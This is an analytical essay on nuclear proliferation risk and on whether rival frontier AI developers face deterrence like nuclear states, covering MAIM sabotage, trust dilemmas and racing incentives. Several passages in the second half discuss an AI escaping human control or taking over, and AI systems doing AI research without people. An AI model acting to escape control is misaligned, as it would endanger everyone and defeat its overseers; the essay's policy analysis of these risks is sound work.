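Several of the things that held the number of nuclear states down have weakened. Washington and Moscow no longer cooperate as they did in 1977 over South Africa's test site in the Kalahari. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The United States, which long opposed the spread of enrichment, has now agreed to consider it for a country that has threatened to build a bomb. Allies trust American protection less, and any government asked to give up its weapons knows that Ukraine gave up the Soviet ones on its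 territory and was later invaded. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites may frighten some governments out of starting a programme, but it may also persuade others that stopping short of a weapon is dangerous.

The world is still unlikely to have twenty nuclear-armed states soon. If states got the bomb at twice the rate they have since 1970, about three more would have it by 2046. Reaching twenty by then would take eleven more, a faster spread than even between 1945 and 1967, when six states got the bomb.

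That calculation assumes that one state's decision does not affect another's, but sometimes it does. China's test in 1964 gave India a reason to build a bomb, and India's test gave Pakistan one. China's test also alarmed Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, but all three depended on the United States and none built a weapon. If Iran tested a weapon, Saudi Arabia and perhaps Turkey would face a similar choice, and much would depend on whether they believed another country's promise to protect them.

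## How does the risk of nuclear war change as the number of nuclear-armed states grows?

If three more states got the bomb by 2046, the number of nuclear-armed states would rise by a third, from nine to twelve, but the number of pairs that could fight a nuclear war with each other would nearly double, from 36 to 66. A group of n states forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each state has n − 1 possible opponents and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Fifteen states would form 105 pairs.

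Most of these pairs have no reason to fight. Britain and France do not plan for war with each other, and neither do India and Israel. A short list of hostile pairs today would include seven of the 36: Russia with the United States, Britain and France; the United States with China and North Korea; and India with Pakistan and China. An Iranian bomb would add nine pairs, but only two clearly hostile ones, with Israel and the United States.

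Counting only hostile pairs greatly lowers the total, but it does not always slow the growth. If each of the next six nuclear-armed states had one armed enemy, there would be 13 hostile pairs among fifteen states, a little under twice as many as now. If each had two, there would be 19, and the danger would grow almost as steeply as the count of all pairs. So the identity of the new states matters more than their number. Hostility also changes over time. China and the Soviet Union were allies in the 1950s and fought each other in 1969, and China and Russia are now on good terms again.

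### How small risks add up

If a pair of nuclear-armed states has the same chance p of nuclear war every year, the chance of at least one war in t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t. At 0.1 per cent a year, that is 4.9 per cent over 50 years. Five such pairs go through 250 pair-years in that time, which raises the chance of at least one war to 22 per cent. If all 36 pairs among the nine nuclear-armed states ran the same risk, it would be 83 per cent.

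These totals assume that the pairs are independent, which may make them too high. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that deterrence never fails for anyone, and a 10 per cent chance that it is flawed and every pair has a 1 per cent risk each year. The average risk per pair is still 0.1 per cent a year, but the chance of a war among five pairs over 50 years is now 9 per cent, because the pairs are either all safe or all in danger. A restraint that all governments share, such as the nuclear taboo, would have a similar effect.

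The totals could also be too low, because one rivalry can make another worse. If several simultaneous rivalries doubled each pair's risk to 0.2 per cent a year, the 50-year risk for five pairs would be 39 per cent. The formula also doesn't distinguish one nuclear war from three at the same time. A first nuclear attack might horrify other governments into caution, or might persuade them that nobody punishes nuclear use.

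### What 77 years without a nuclear war can prove

At least two states have had the bomb since the Soviet test of August 1949, and no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since. Like the 81 years without any nuclear use, this record does not rule out a substantial risk. At 95 per cent confidence, the 77-year record is compatible with a constant yearly risk of up to about 3.8 per cent.

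The number of pairs of nuclear-armed states grew from one in 1949 to 36 in 2006, when North Korea first tested a weapon. Adding up every pair for every year gives roughly 1,690 pair-years, using the usual dates for each arsenal and leaving out South Africa. More than two fifths of them have come since 2006. With no nuclear war in that record, the upper limit on the risk is about 0.18 per cent per pair per year. That allows a yearly risk of up to 6 per cent for 36 pairs and 17 per cent for the 105 pairs that fifteen nuclear-armed states would form. These figures aren't forecasts, since the true rate may be close to zero and the calculation assumes the same risk for Britain and France as for India and Pakistan. But the early decades, when few states had the bomb, provide little evidence about a world with fifteen.

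The wider peace among great powers is not much better evidence. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated many histories in which the chance of a war never changed and the wars varied in size as they really did between 1823 and 2003. Most of these histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one from 1940 to 2003, which had five large wars in 64 years. So the peace after 1945 could have happened even if nuclear weapons had no effect. But this doesn't rule out an effect, because large wars are so rare that a moderate fall in the risk would be very hard to detect.

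### Fewer deliberate wars, more accidental ones

All these calculations assume that each pair's risk stays the same as new states get the bomb. Waltz would have objected that governments become more careful when more of their opponents can retaliate. Intriligator and Brito (1981), in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, allowed for this by separating deliberate war from accidental war. Another nuclear-armed state can lower the chance of deliberate war, because a government considering an attack has one more possible enemy to fear. It also adds crews, warheads and warning systems that can go wrong, which raises the chance of accidental war, so the total risk may rise or fall.

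Some invented numbers show how the total could do both. Suppose the yearly chance of deliberate war is 1 per cent divided by the number of nuclear-armed states, and each state adds 0.02 per cent to the chance of accidental war:

| Nuclear-armed states | Deliberate war | Accidental war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50% | 0.04% | 0.54% |
| 5 | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 9 | 0.11% | 0.18% | 0.29% |
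| 15 | 0.07% | 0.30% | 0.37% |

The total risk is lowest at about seven states and then rises. If each state added 0.1 per cent instead, the total would start rising after the third state. An optimist and a pessimist could accept the same model and still disagree about whether the world is already past the lowest point.

Brito and Intriligator (1996) later warned in *Proliferation and the Probability of War* that knowing the direction of each effect is not enough to tell whether the total risk rises or falls. Suppose each of nine states has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of starting a nuclear war, which adds up to 0.9 per cent. If a tenth state gets the bomb and all ten become more careful, cutting each one's chance to 0.095 per cent, the total still rises to 0.95 per cent. The total falls only if each state's chance drops by more than a tenth, and most models in economics and political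 science cannot predict changes that precisely.

They thought accidents and other inadvertent behaviour would probably matter most. Their models do not prove this, but it fits what Sagan found in American records. An accident becomes a war only if someone responds to it. A stray missile between friendly states leads to an apology, so the risk of accidental war may depend on the number of pairs of hostile states as well as the number of arsenals.

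### What a third state adds

Counting pairs of nuclear-armed states assumes that every nuclear war has two sides and that each knows who the other is. In the Cold War, an American president who saw a large missile attack would have known where it came from. The source of an attack launched at sea is becoming less certain. Kristensen and Korda report that submarine-based nuclear weapons have been spreading, especially among the four nuclear-armed states of the Indo-Pacific (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea). Satellites can detect where a ballistic missile leaves the water, but the location may not identify the submarine, and cruise missiles are harder to track.

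An attacker that might stay anonymous runs less risk of retaliation. If the chance of retaliation is 5 per cent and the victim has only a 40 per cent chance of blaming the right state, the attacker's risk falls to 2 per cent. By Waltz's arithmetic, that could still be enough to deter it. The greater danger is that the victim retaliates against the wrong state, which would then have good reason to strike back. Laboratories can learn much about a bomb from its fallout, but the analysis takes days, and a government at war would probably assume that its current enemy was responsible. Strategists in the 1960s used the term **catalytic war** for a war between two states that a third state sets off.

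Third states can also join a war. Bunn asks whether, in a world with many nuclear powers, the others would enter a war or stay out, and nobody knows the answer. SIPRI (2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as the year before. Nuclear-armed states fought in four of them, and six of the nine such states fought in at least one. North Korea fought alongside Russia against Ukraine, and the United States fought alongside Israel against Iran, but neither Ukraine nor Iran had nuclear weapons. A coalition war against a nuclear-armed opponent would be much harder to keep limited, because several governments would have to agree on where to stop.

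A state with two rivals has a further problem, because the forces it needs against one will alarm the other. China is expanding its arsenal mainly because of its rivalry with the United States, but the expansion could also lead India and Pakistan to build more weapons. India, which lost a war to China in 1962, sees the new Chinese missiles as a threat, and the Indian weapons meant for China could also destroy bases in Pakistan. If China reached 1,000 warheads, and India and Pakistan kept the present ratios of India's arsenal to China's and Pakistan's to India's, India would have about 306 warheads and Pakistan about 274, over 100 more than Pakistan has now.

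So far the chain of reactions from China to India to Pakistan has been weaker than that. Between 2020 and 2026 SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal almost doubled, from 320 warheads to 620, but India's rose by only about a quarter, and Pakistan's from 160 to 170. Both may have decided, as Waltz expected, that they did not need to keep up. The chain is easier to see in the types of weapons. India's submarines and longer-range missiles make the most sense against China, but Pakistani officials now cite India's submarines and canister-stored missiles as reasons to review their own deployments.

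### After New START

The United States and Russia had a treaty to limit this kind of competition, New START, from 2011 until 5 February 2026, including a five-year extension agreed in 2021. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). SIPRI's figures for deployed warheads are higher partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

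In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, but without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty lapsed with no successor in place, and that day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported no active negotiations on new limits, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking.

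The United States and Russia can both increase their deployed forces by putting more warheads on their existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, told a Senate committee that Russia could pull ahead in such a race (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The treaty's end did not make either country's cities more vulnerable, since the 1,550 warheads it allowed each side were already enough to destroy them. But each side now has to guess more about the other's forces, and military planners tend to prepare for the worse possibility.

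China is the main reason the old arrangement would be hard to restore. It has never accepted limits on its long-range nuclear forces, and the US Department of Defense expects it to have 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. When the treaty expired, a Chinese spokesman said that China's arsenal was on a "totally different scale" from those of Russia and the United States. He had a point, because an equal limit at China's present level would require both countries to scrap more than four fifths of their usable warheads, and one at their level would let China build thousands more.

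American planners have to decide whether they need enough weapons for Russia and China together. SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that by January 2025 China had finished or nearly finished about 350 new missile silos. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 700, almost half the total that New START allowed the United States to deploy. If the United States added 700 warheads, Russia could not be sure they were all meant for China.

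Three rival states cannot each have as many warheads as the other two combined, and a race can start even if only one of them tries. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, while Russia wants as many as the United States. If China has 620, the United States needs another 620 every time Russia catches up. The race ends only if one of them accepts having fewer than it wants. Waltz would say that either could safely do so, because a state needs only enough surviving warheads to retaliate. That is right for a state that only wants to deter attack, but it does not help one that also plans to destroy its enemies' missiles before they can be fired, as the United States does, because each new silo is another target.

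### What experts think the yearly risk is

Since the historical record cannot settle the matter, researchers have tried to estimate the risk in other ways. One method comes from nuclear power plant safety, where analysts break a possible accident into steps, estimate how likely each step is and multiply the results. A similar chain for nuclear war might run from crisis to fighting to nuclear use. If two hostile states have a serious crisis once in ten years, one crisis in ten leads to major fighting, and one such fight in a hundred turns nuclear, the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent. If each of the three guesses could be wrong by a factor of three, the true figure could be up to 27 times higher or lower.

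The engineer Martin Hellman points out that the method suits a cooling pump, which either works or has failed, better than a crisis, which can be more or less dangerous and depends heavily on the people involved. He still thinks an estimate accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude is worth having, because people disagree by far more than that. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios that could lead to war and collects 60 past incidents that might have done so. Such incidents show how often a chain of events that could lead to war begins, but not how close each one came to war. President Kennedy reportedly guessed that the Cuban crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. If he was right, that crisis alone carried about as much risk as 77 years at a risk of 0.5 per cent a year.

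Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events accurately. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave a 1 per cent chance. Over about 20 years, those figures imply yearly risks of about 0.25 and 0.05 per cent. Typical participants spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote some 4,200 words to explain their answers.

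They also collected earlier surveys, including one by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in 1997, one for Senator Richard Lugar in 2005 and a forecasting tournament in 2022:

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 0.68% |
| Lugar, 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 12 experts | A tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 0.12% |
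| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 0.06% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 110 experts | 10 million killed by 2045 | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 41 superforecasters | 10 million killed by 2045 | about 0.05% |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions, since the use of a single small warhead would count in the first two surveys but not in the others. All the estimates are below 3.8 per cent, the highest rate consistent with the record, so 77 years without nuclear war neither confirm nor refute any of them. Nobody has a track record on events this rare, and the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered much sooner. The experts may overrate a danger they spend their careers studying. Few of those surveyed in 2024 came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

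The 2024 survey is more useful for comparing dangers than for estimating the total risk. Participants thought a conflict between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across that rivalry, the United States and China, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. An accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon would not have changed the median forecast. This seems to conflict with Brito and Intriligator's view that accidents matter most, although a false alarm is a different kind of accident from an accidental explosion. The median expert thought that a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter, but gave it only a 15 per cent chance. According to a seminar summary published by the Belfer Center, respondents thought no-first-use pledges mattered relatively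 little.

Williams and colleagues also asked experts how one more nuclear-armed state would change the risk. The median expert gave Iran a 25 per cent chance of getting the bomb by 2030 and thought an Iranian bomb would raise the risk of a catastrophe by half, from 5 to about 7.5 per cent. A tenth nuclear-armed state would increase the number of pairs of such states by only a quarter, so the experts evidently thought Iran more dangerous than an average newcomer. Part of the increase may have nothing to do with the bomb itself, because if Iran had built one, inspections would probably also have failed and Israel would probably be considering another attack.

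## How far do competing AI developers resemble nuclear-armed states?

Many researchers, and the heads of several leading companies, think a future AI could escape human control and kill everyone. That would be a **shared downside**, a catastrophe that harms whoever causes it along with everyone else. If governments have been careful with nuclear weapons because they fear for their own cities, a similar fear might restrain **frontier AI developers**, the companies and state projects that train the most capable systems.

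Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, told CNN in 2023 that "if there's a nuclear war, we all lose" (BigDATAwire, 2023). He thought the same was true of an AI takeover, so the United States and China should be able to agree on limits on AI. But he had not signed a petition for a pause in AI research, because he thought Chinese researchers would carry on. MIT Sloan reports that he also called the development of AI inevitable while countries and companies compete.

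The threat of losing control of an AI is in one way a stronger deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack has to decide to retaliate, and the attacker can hope that it won't, whereas an AI that had escaped control would do its damage whatever anybody decided. If the chance of losing control replaces the chance of retaliation in Waltz's argument, even a small chance should be enough to stop a developer that expects losing control to destroy it.

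A nuclear-armed state can avoid retaliation by not attacking, but a developer that stops work avoids only the danger from its own system, and its staff could still be killed by a rival's. Suppose two developers are racing, the first system finished determines the outcome for everyone, and either system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If one developer withdraws, the other finishes and the risk is still 10 per cent, so the developer that withdrew has lost the prize and is no safer. Fear of catastrophe gives both developers a reason to want a joint halt, but little reason to stop alone.

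### The two cases compared

| Feature | Nuclear-armed states | Competing AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Owning and using | A state can keep weapons for decades without firing them | Building or running the system may itself do the harm |
| Source of the harm | A deliberate reply by a known enemy | An accident, perhaps with one's own system |
| Size of the harm | Known since 1945 | Disputed, from negligible to human extinction |
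| Gain from going first | Small if the victim can retaliate | Possibly decisive |
| Standing still | An old arsenal still deters | A developer that stops falls behind |
| Capable actors | Nine governments | A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Organisations | Prone to accidents and concealment | Probably prone to the same faults |
| Who would suffer | Leaders and their people | Developers and everyone else |

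Nuclear deterrence depends on the difference between owning a weapon and using it, since each side is safer for having warheads it hopes never to fire. That difference may not exist for advanced AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote of AI, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." He concluded that a country that kept a promise not to build advanced AI would have nothing to respond with if its rival secretly built it.

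Ash overstates this a little. A company can train an AI model without releasing it and delete it if it looks dangerous, and a model does nothing while nobody is running it. But a developer gains little from a model it never runs. It also has to run the model to find out whether it is dangerous, and a capable enough model could do harm during the tests. Some states store their warheads apart from their missiles. The nearest equivalent for AI is to keep a model on isolated computers, where it could not do most of the work that makes it valuable.

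AI developers also face a different kind of danger than nuclear-armed states do. A state that attacks risks retaliation from a known enemy, and its leader can talk to that enemy, signal to it and avoid the harm by not attacking. An AI developer risks an accident, which it can't prevent by bargaining. The US Military Academy's Modern War Institute points out that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. The developer's own staff also estimate the chance of failure. A president may doubt a general who promises a perfect first strike, because the enemy has a strong reason to spoil it. An executive has less reason to doubt engineers who say the company's system is safe, although they may be just as wrong.

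The effect of a nuclear weapon on a city is well known, but estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). The 2026 essay reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who founded its competitor xAI, have given figures of 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance is "not zero". Others think the chance is close to zero.

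Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations showed that the real risk was lower. A developer who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent and continues anyway is accepting a risk more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. But Compton's colleagues could calculate the risk from known physics, and nobody can yet do that for AI, so a developer that wants to continue can choose to believe a low estimate without contradicting any settled fact.

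Firing nuclear weapons first gains a country little if the other side can fire back, as Goldstein and Salib point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). Reaching advanced AI first might give a country a large advantage, if it could then invent new weapons faster than others could respond. Experts disagree about this. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether such an AI would change the nuclear balance or would mainly give more actors destructive abilities.

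Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line, that the American lead over China has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three, and that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on global risks, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that the stakes depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI. If it does, the country that comes second can still threaten to retaliate, so no other country can simply impose its will on it. Nuclear weapons might then calm the AI race by making it less dangerous to come second.

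A nuclear-armed state can stop building weapons and remain safe, because a warhead from the 1980s can still destroy a city. An AI company that stopped improving its models would soon lose customers, investors and staff. Hinton told Fortune that, for the companies' owners, short-term profits drive the research. It is therefore harder to restrain AI companies through fear, because they would have to stop something they are already doing, which is visible and looks like giving in, whereas nuclear deterrence mostly has to keep governments from starting something.

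### Where the likeness holds

There are few nuclear-armed states and few leading AI developers, because both technologies need scarce materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a leading AI model needs huge numbers of specialised chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024) reported in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But they also counted 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and only two built by governments. Many models just behind the best ones are also free to download, which has no equivalent in nuclear weapons. The leading AI developers may be about as few as the nuclear-armed states, but their followers are much closer behind.

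Scott Sagan's theory that large organisations hide mistakes and forget what their targets are for should apply to AI companies as well as to armies. A team under pressure to release a model has the same reasons as a missile crew to keep quiet about a fault. Companies may be at greater risk, since they have competitors to beat every few months and usually lack the long-established safety rules of a nuclear force. On the other hand, AI systems fail often and in small ways, so their makers can learn from thousands of minor errors, whereas armies have had only a few dozen frightening nuclear accidents to learn from.

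The people who decide to build a dangerous AI would be harmed along with everyone else, as presidents and generals would in a nuclear war, but this restrains them less than it seems to. A developer who is sure that a rival will build a dangerous AI anyway has as little to lose as a ruler who expects to fall whatever he does. A reader who commented on the 2026 essay added that an individual leader might accept a risk that would be terrible for his country because he hopes advanced AI would save him from ageing and death.

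Companies have an advantage over nuclear-armed states in that a government can order all the companies in its country to stop at once, whereas no authority can do this to India and Pakistan. Klyman and Piliero suggest extending this control internationally by making governments responsible for their companies' AI, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does for private activities in space. They also note that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a weapon. A developer that would be harmed by a rival's safety failure has the same reason to help that rival with safety, as long as the help doesn't also make the rival's systems more capable.

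### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

An accident makes a poor deterrent because no enemy is threatening to cause it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), however, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would threaten to wreck any rival project that came close to **superintelligence**, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

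"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state building superintelligence would threaten every other state. If it lost control of the system, everyone could die, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and any government that understood this would not start one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War name for the superpowers' vulnerability to each other.

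The main activity that *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of one AI researcher, each working about a hundred times as fast as a human. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper argues that people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

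The threats would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the rival's developers, then secretly damage their work, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections. They also want governments to agree not to shield their projects, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They think shielding is impractical anyway, since burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

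### Would the threat work?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), doubted the comparison between AI developers and nuclear-armed states in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, which listed seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, is visible on its way and reveals who sent it. The victim's weapons will probably survive and reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They judged that AI lacked four of these conditions and that the other three were in doubt.

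Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that there is no clear line between acceptable and dangerous AI development. AI improves gradually, so a state could move towards superintelligence in steps, each too small to justify an attack. A government might not even recognise a dangerous project. Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that the threat of attack was believable. In 2018 the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to risk that to stop an American project, and might prefer the risk of American dominance.

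The punishment may also be too mild. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have argued that nuclear retaliation destroys the attacker's cities, while sabotage destroys only a state's AI project, which it would also lose by stopping voluntarily. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100, expects to spend 1 on the project and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that sabotage will ruin it. The project is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 19. Unless sabotage is almost certain to succeed, it slows such a government without deterring it, and any deterrence has to come from the danger of war.

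Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later tried to put a number on the whole argument. He separated the prediction that states will behave this way from the claim that they should, and broke the prediction into three steps:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely).
- China would then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60 per cent, if the first step holds).
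- The United States would back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent, if the first two hold).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's guesses, but they illustrate how a plausible story can become unlikely when every step has to hold. Delaney also pointed out that his calculation treats the United States as a single actor, although private companies make many of the important decisions there.

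Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that critics were judging the idea by the wrong standard. Under MAIM, a state would strike the project before suffering any harm, so deterrence does not rely on retaliation. The attacker doesn't need to be identified either, since the prospect of sabotage can discourage a developer. Threats can also work without exact limits. No one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, they noted, although nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. They also argued that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of war, and that announced steps and inspections would reduce that danger. Nuclear deterrence, they added, has lasted although its conditions were never perfect.

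They are right about that last point, as the false alarms of the Cold War show. Their argument about secrecy is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which would hide an attack. But a developer that blames a software bug has received no warning and will try again. The steps least likely to start a war are therefore also least likely to deter anyone. A state that wants its threat noticed has to act more openly, which brings back the danger of escalation.

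Hendrycks and Khoja compared their idea to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison has become less convincing, since a longer war followed and Iran's enriched uranium is still unaccounted for. Copies of an AI model would be even easier to hide than uranium, although the data centres needed to train a new model would not.

Developers who expect sabotage will also try to protect themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, acknowledges that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks, states could threaten them only with missiles. The original strategy also contains a conflict, because Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to keep their models safe from terrorists but remain open to spying and sabotage by great powers. Security that stops criminals but not the Chinese or American intelligence services may be possible, but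 it would be hard to maintain on purpose.

### Is the race necessary?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford University question the reasons for racing. They start from two assumptions made by supporters of an American race to superintelligence, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that if both assumptions hold, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

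A US project to build superintelligence before its rivals would carry three risks. The first is war, because a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, could not find the project or thought they were likely to win themselves. If they did not understand superintelligence, there would be no race to win. A project of that scale is unlikely to stay secret. If they thought they were likely to win, the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. The second risk is loss of control. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved so fast that nobody else could catch up, and that is when its makers would find it hardest to control. The third is that the few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's democracy.

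Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do so. If racing alone were worth 9.5, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent. The trust needed therefore depends mostly on how attractive winning alone looks.

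According to the 2026 essay, one situation turns into the other when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W ÷ (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of catastrophe. Above that threshold, racing alone against a rival that holds back is a bad bet. If W and D are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is roughly what Ash claimed. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, it is 10 per cent. Ash's remark about making and firing can then support restraint, because if building an AI is more like firing a weapon than owning one, each side has good reason not to build it, provided that the other doesn't.

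A 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, starts from similar assumptions but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more. Because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gains supremacy, each government accepts that risk as part of competing. The article argues that trust will not be enough to stop this and that only changing the rules of the contest could.

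*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the same idea into a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π, where I is the cost of trying, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons and D is the damage from retaliation. With I at 1, D at 1,000 and π at 90 per cent, victory has to be worth more than 112, and the figure rises as war becomes more destructive. In the AI race, π is the chance of keeping control of the system, and a state that waits suffers the same ruin if its rival's system escapes. If the rival is certain to go ahead and has the same chance of success, the expected damage is the same whether the state races or waits, so D cancels out and victory has to be worth only about 1.1.

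Whether a state should build a superintelligence depends heavily on how likely its rival is to build one. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if it holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. Under these assumptions, a state should build whenever its own chance of losing control is smaller than the chance that its rival will build. The Lowy Institute's argument in effect assumes that the rival is almost certain to build, which would justify almost any gamble. In Katzke and Futerman's example, an agreement that lowered the chance of China building from 20 to 5 per cent would reverse the American decision.

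The case for building also depends heavily on treating dominance as no better than extinction. If the United States thought Chinese dominance was a fifth as bad as extinction, and that China was as likely as itself to lose control, holding back would carry the equivalent of a 5.6 per cent risk of extinction, and building would no longer be worth it.

An agreement can't make a rival less likely to build superintelligence unless each side can check on the other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such checks because superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They accept that this could change if developers learned to train models across many small sites or with far fewer chips. Klyman and Piliero say there is already a difficulty because no clear line separates peaceful AI from dangerous AI. An inspector could find a data centre and still not know what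 its computers were being used to train.

A new AI system would leave no physical trace like the radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. American and British weather aircraft collected that dust on paper filters in 1949, according to the Modern War Institute, yet some senior American officials refused to accept that their nuclear monopoly was over until they saw more intelligence.

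## Does a shared danger restrain AI developers as their number grows?

The AI race has more than two competitors, and most of them are companies, though people who compare it with the Cold War usually picture two governments. How much a shared danger restrains these competitors depends on how much of that danger each one takes into account when deciding how careful to be.

Suppose a developer is worth 100 to its owners and can take a shortcut, such as skipping a round of safety tests, that would make it worth 102. The shortcut also adds a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A developer that weighs only its own loss takes the shortcut, because it gains 2 for an expected loss of about 1. The chance of catastrophe is about 2 per cent if two developers do this and 9.6 per cent if ten do (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Each of the ten then has an expected value of about 92, compared with 100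 if all were careful. Yet none of them gains by being careful alone, because the other nine would still create a risk of 8.6 per cent.

In this example, fear for its own survival restrains a developer only from the worst shortcuts. A developer deciding alone would refuse any shortcut that added more than about 2 per cent to the risk, while ten developers deciding together would refuse any that added more than about 0.2 per cent each. Every developer therefore takes risks between those two figures, although all of them would prefer that nobody did. This range widens as the number of developers grows.

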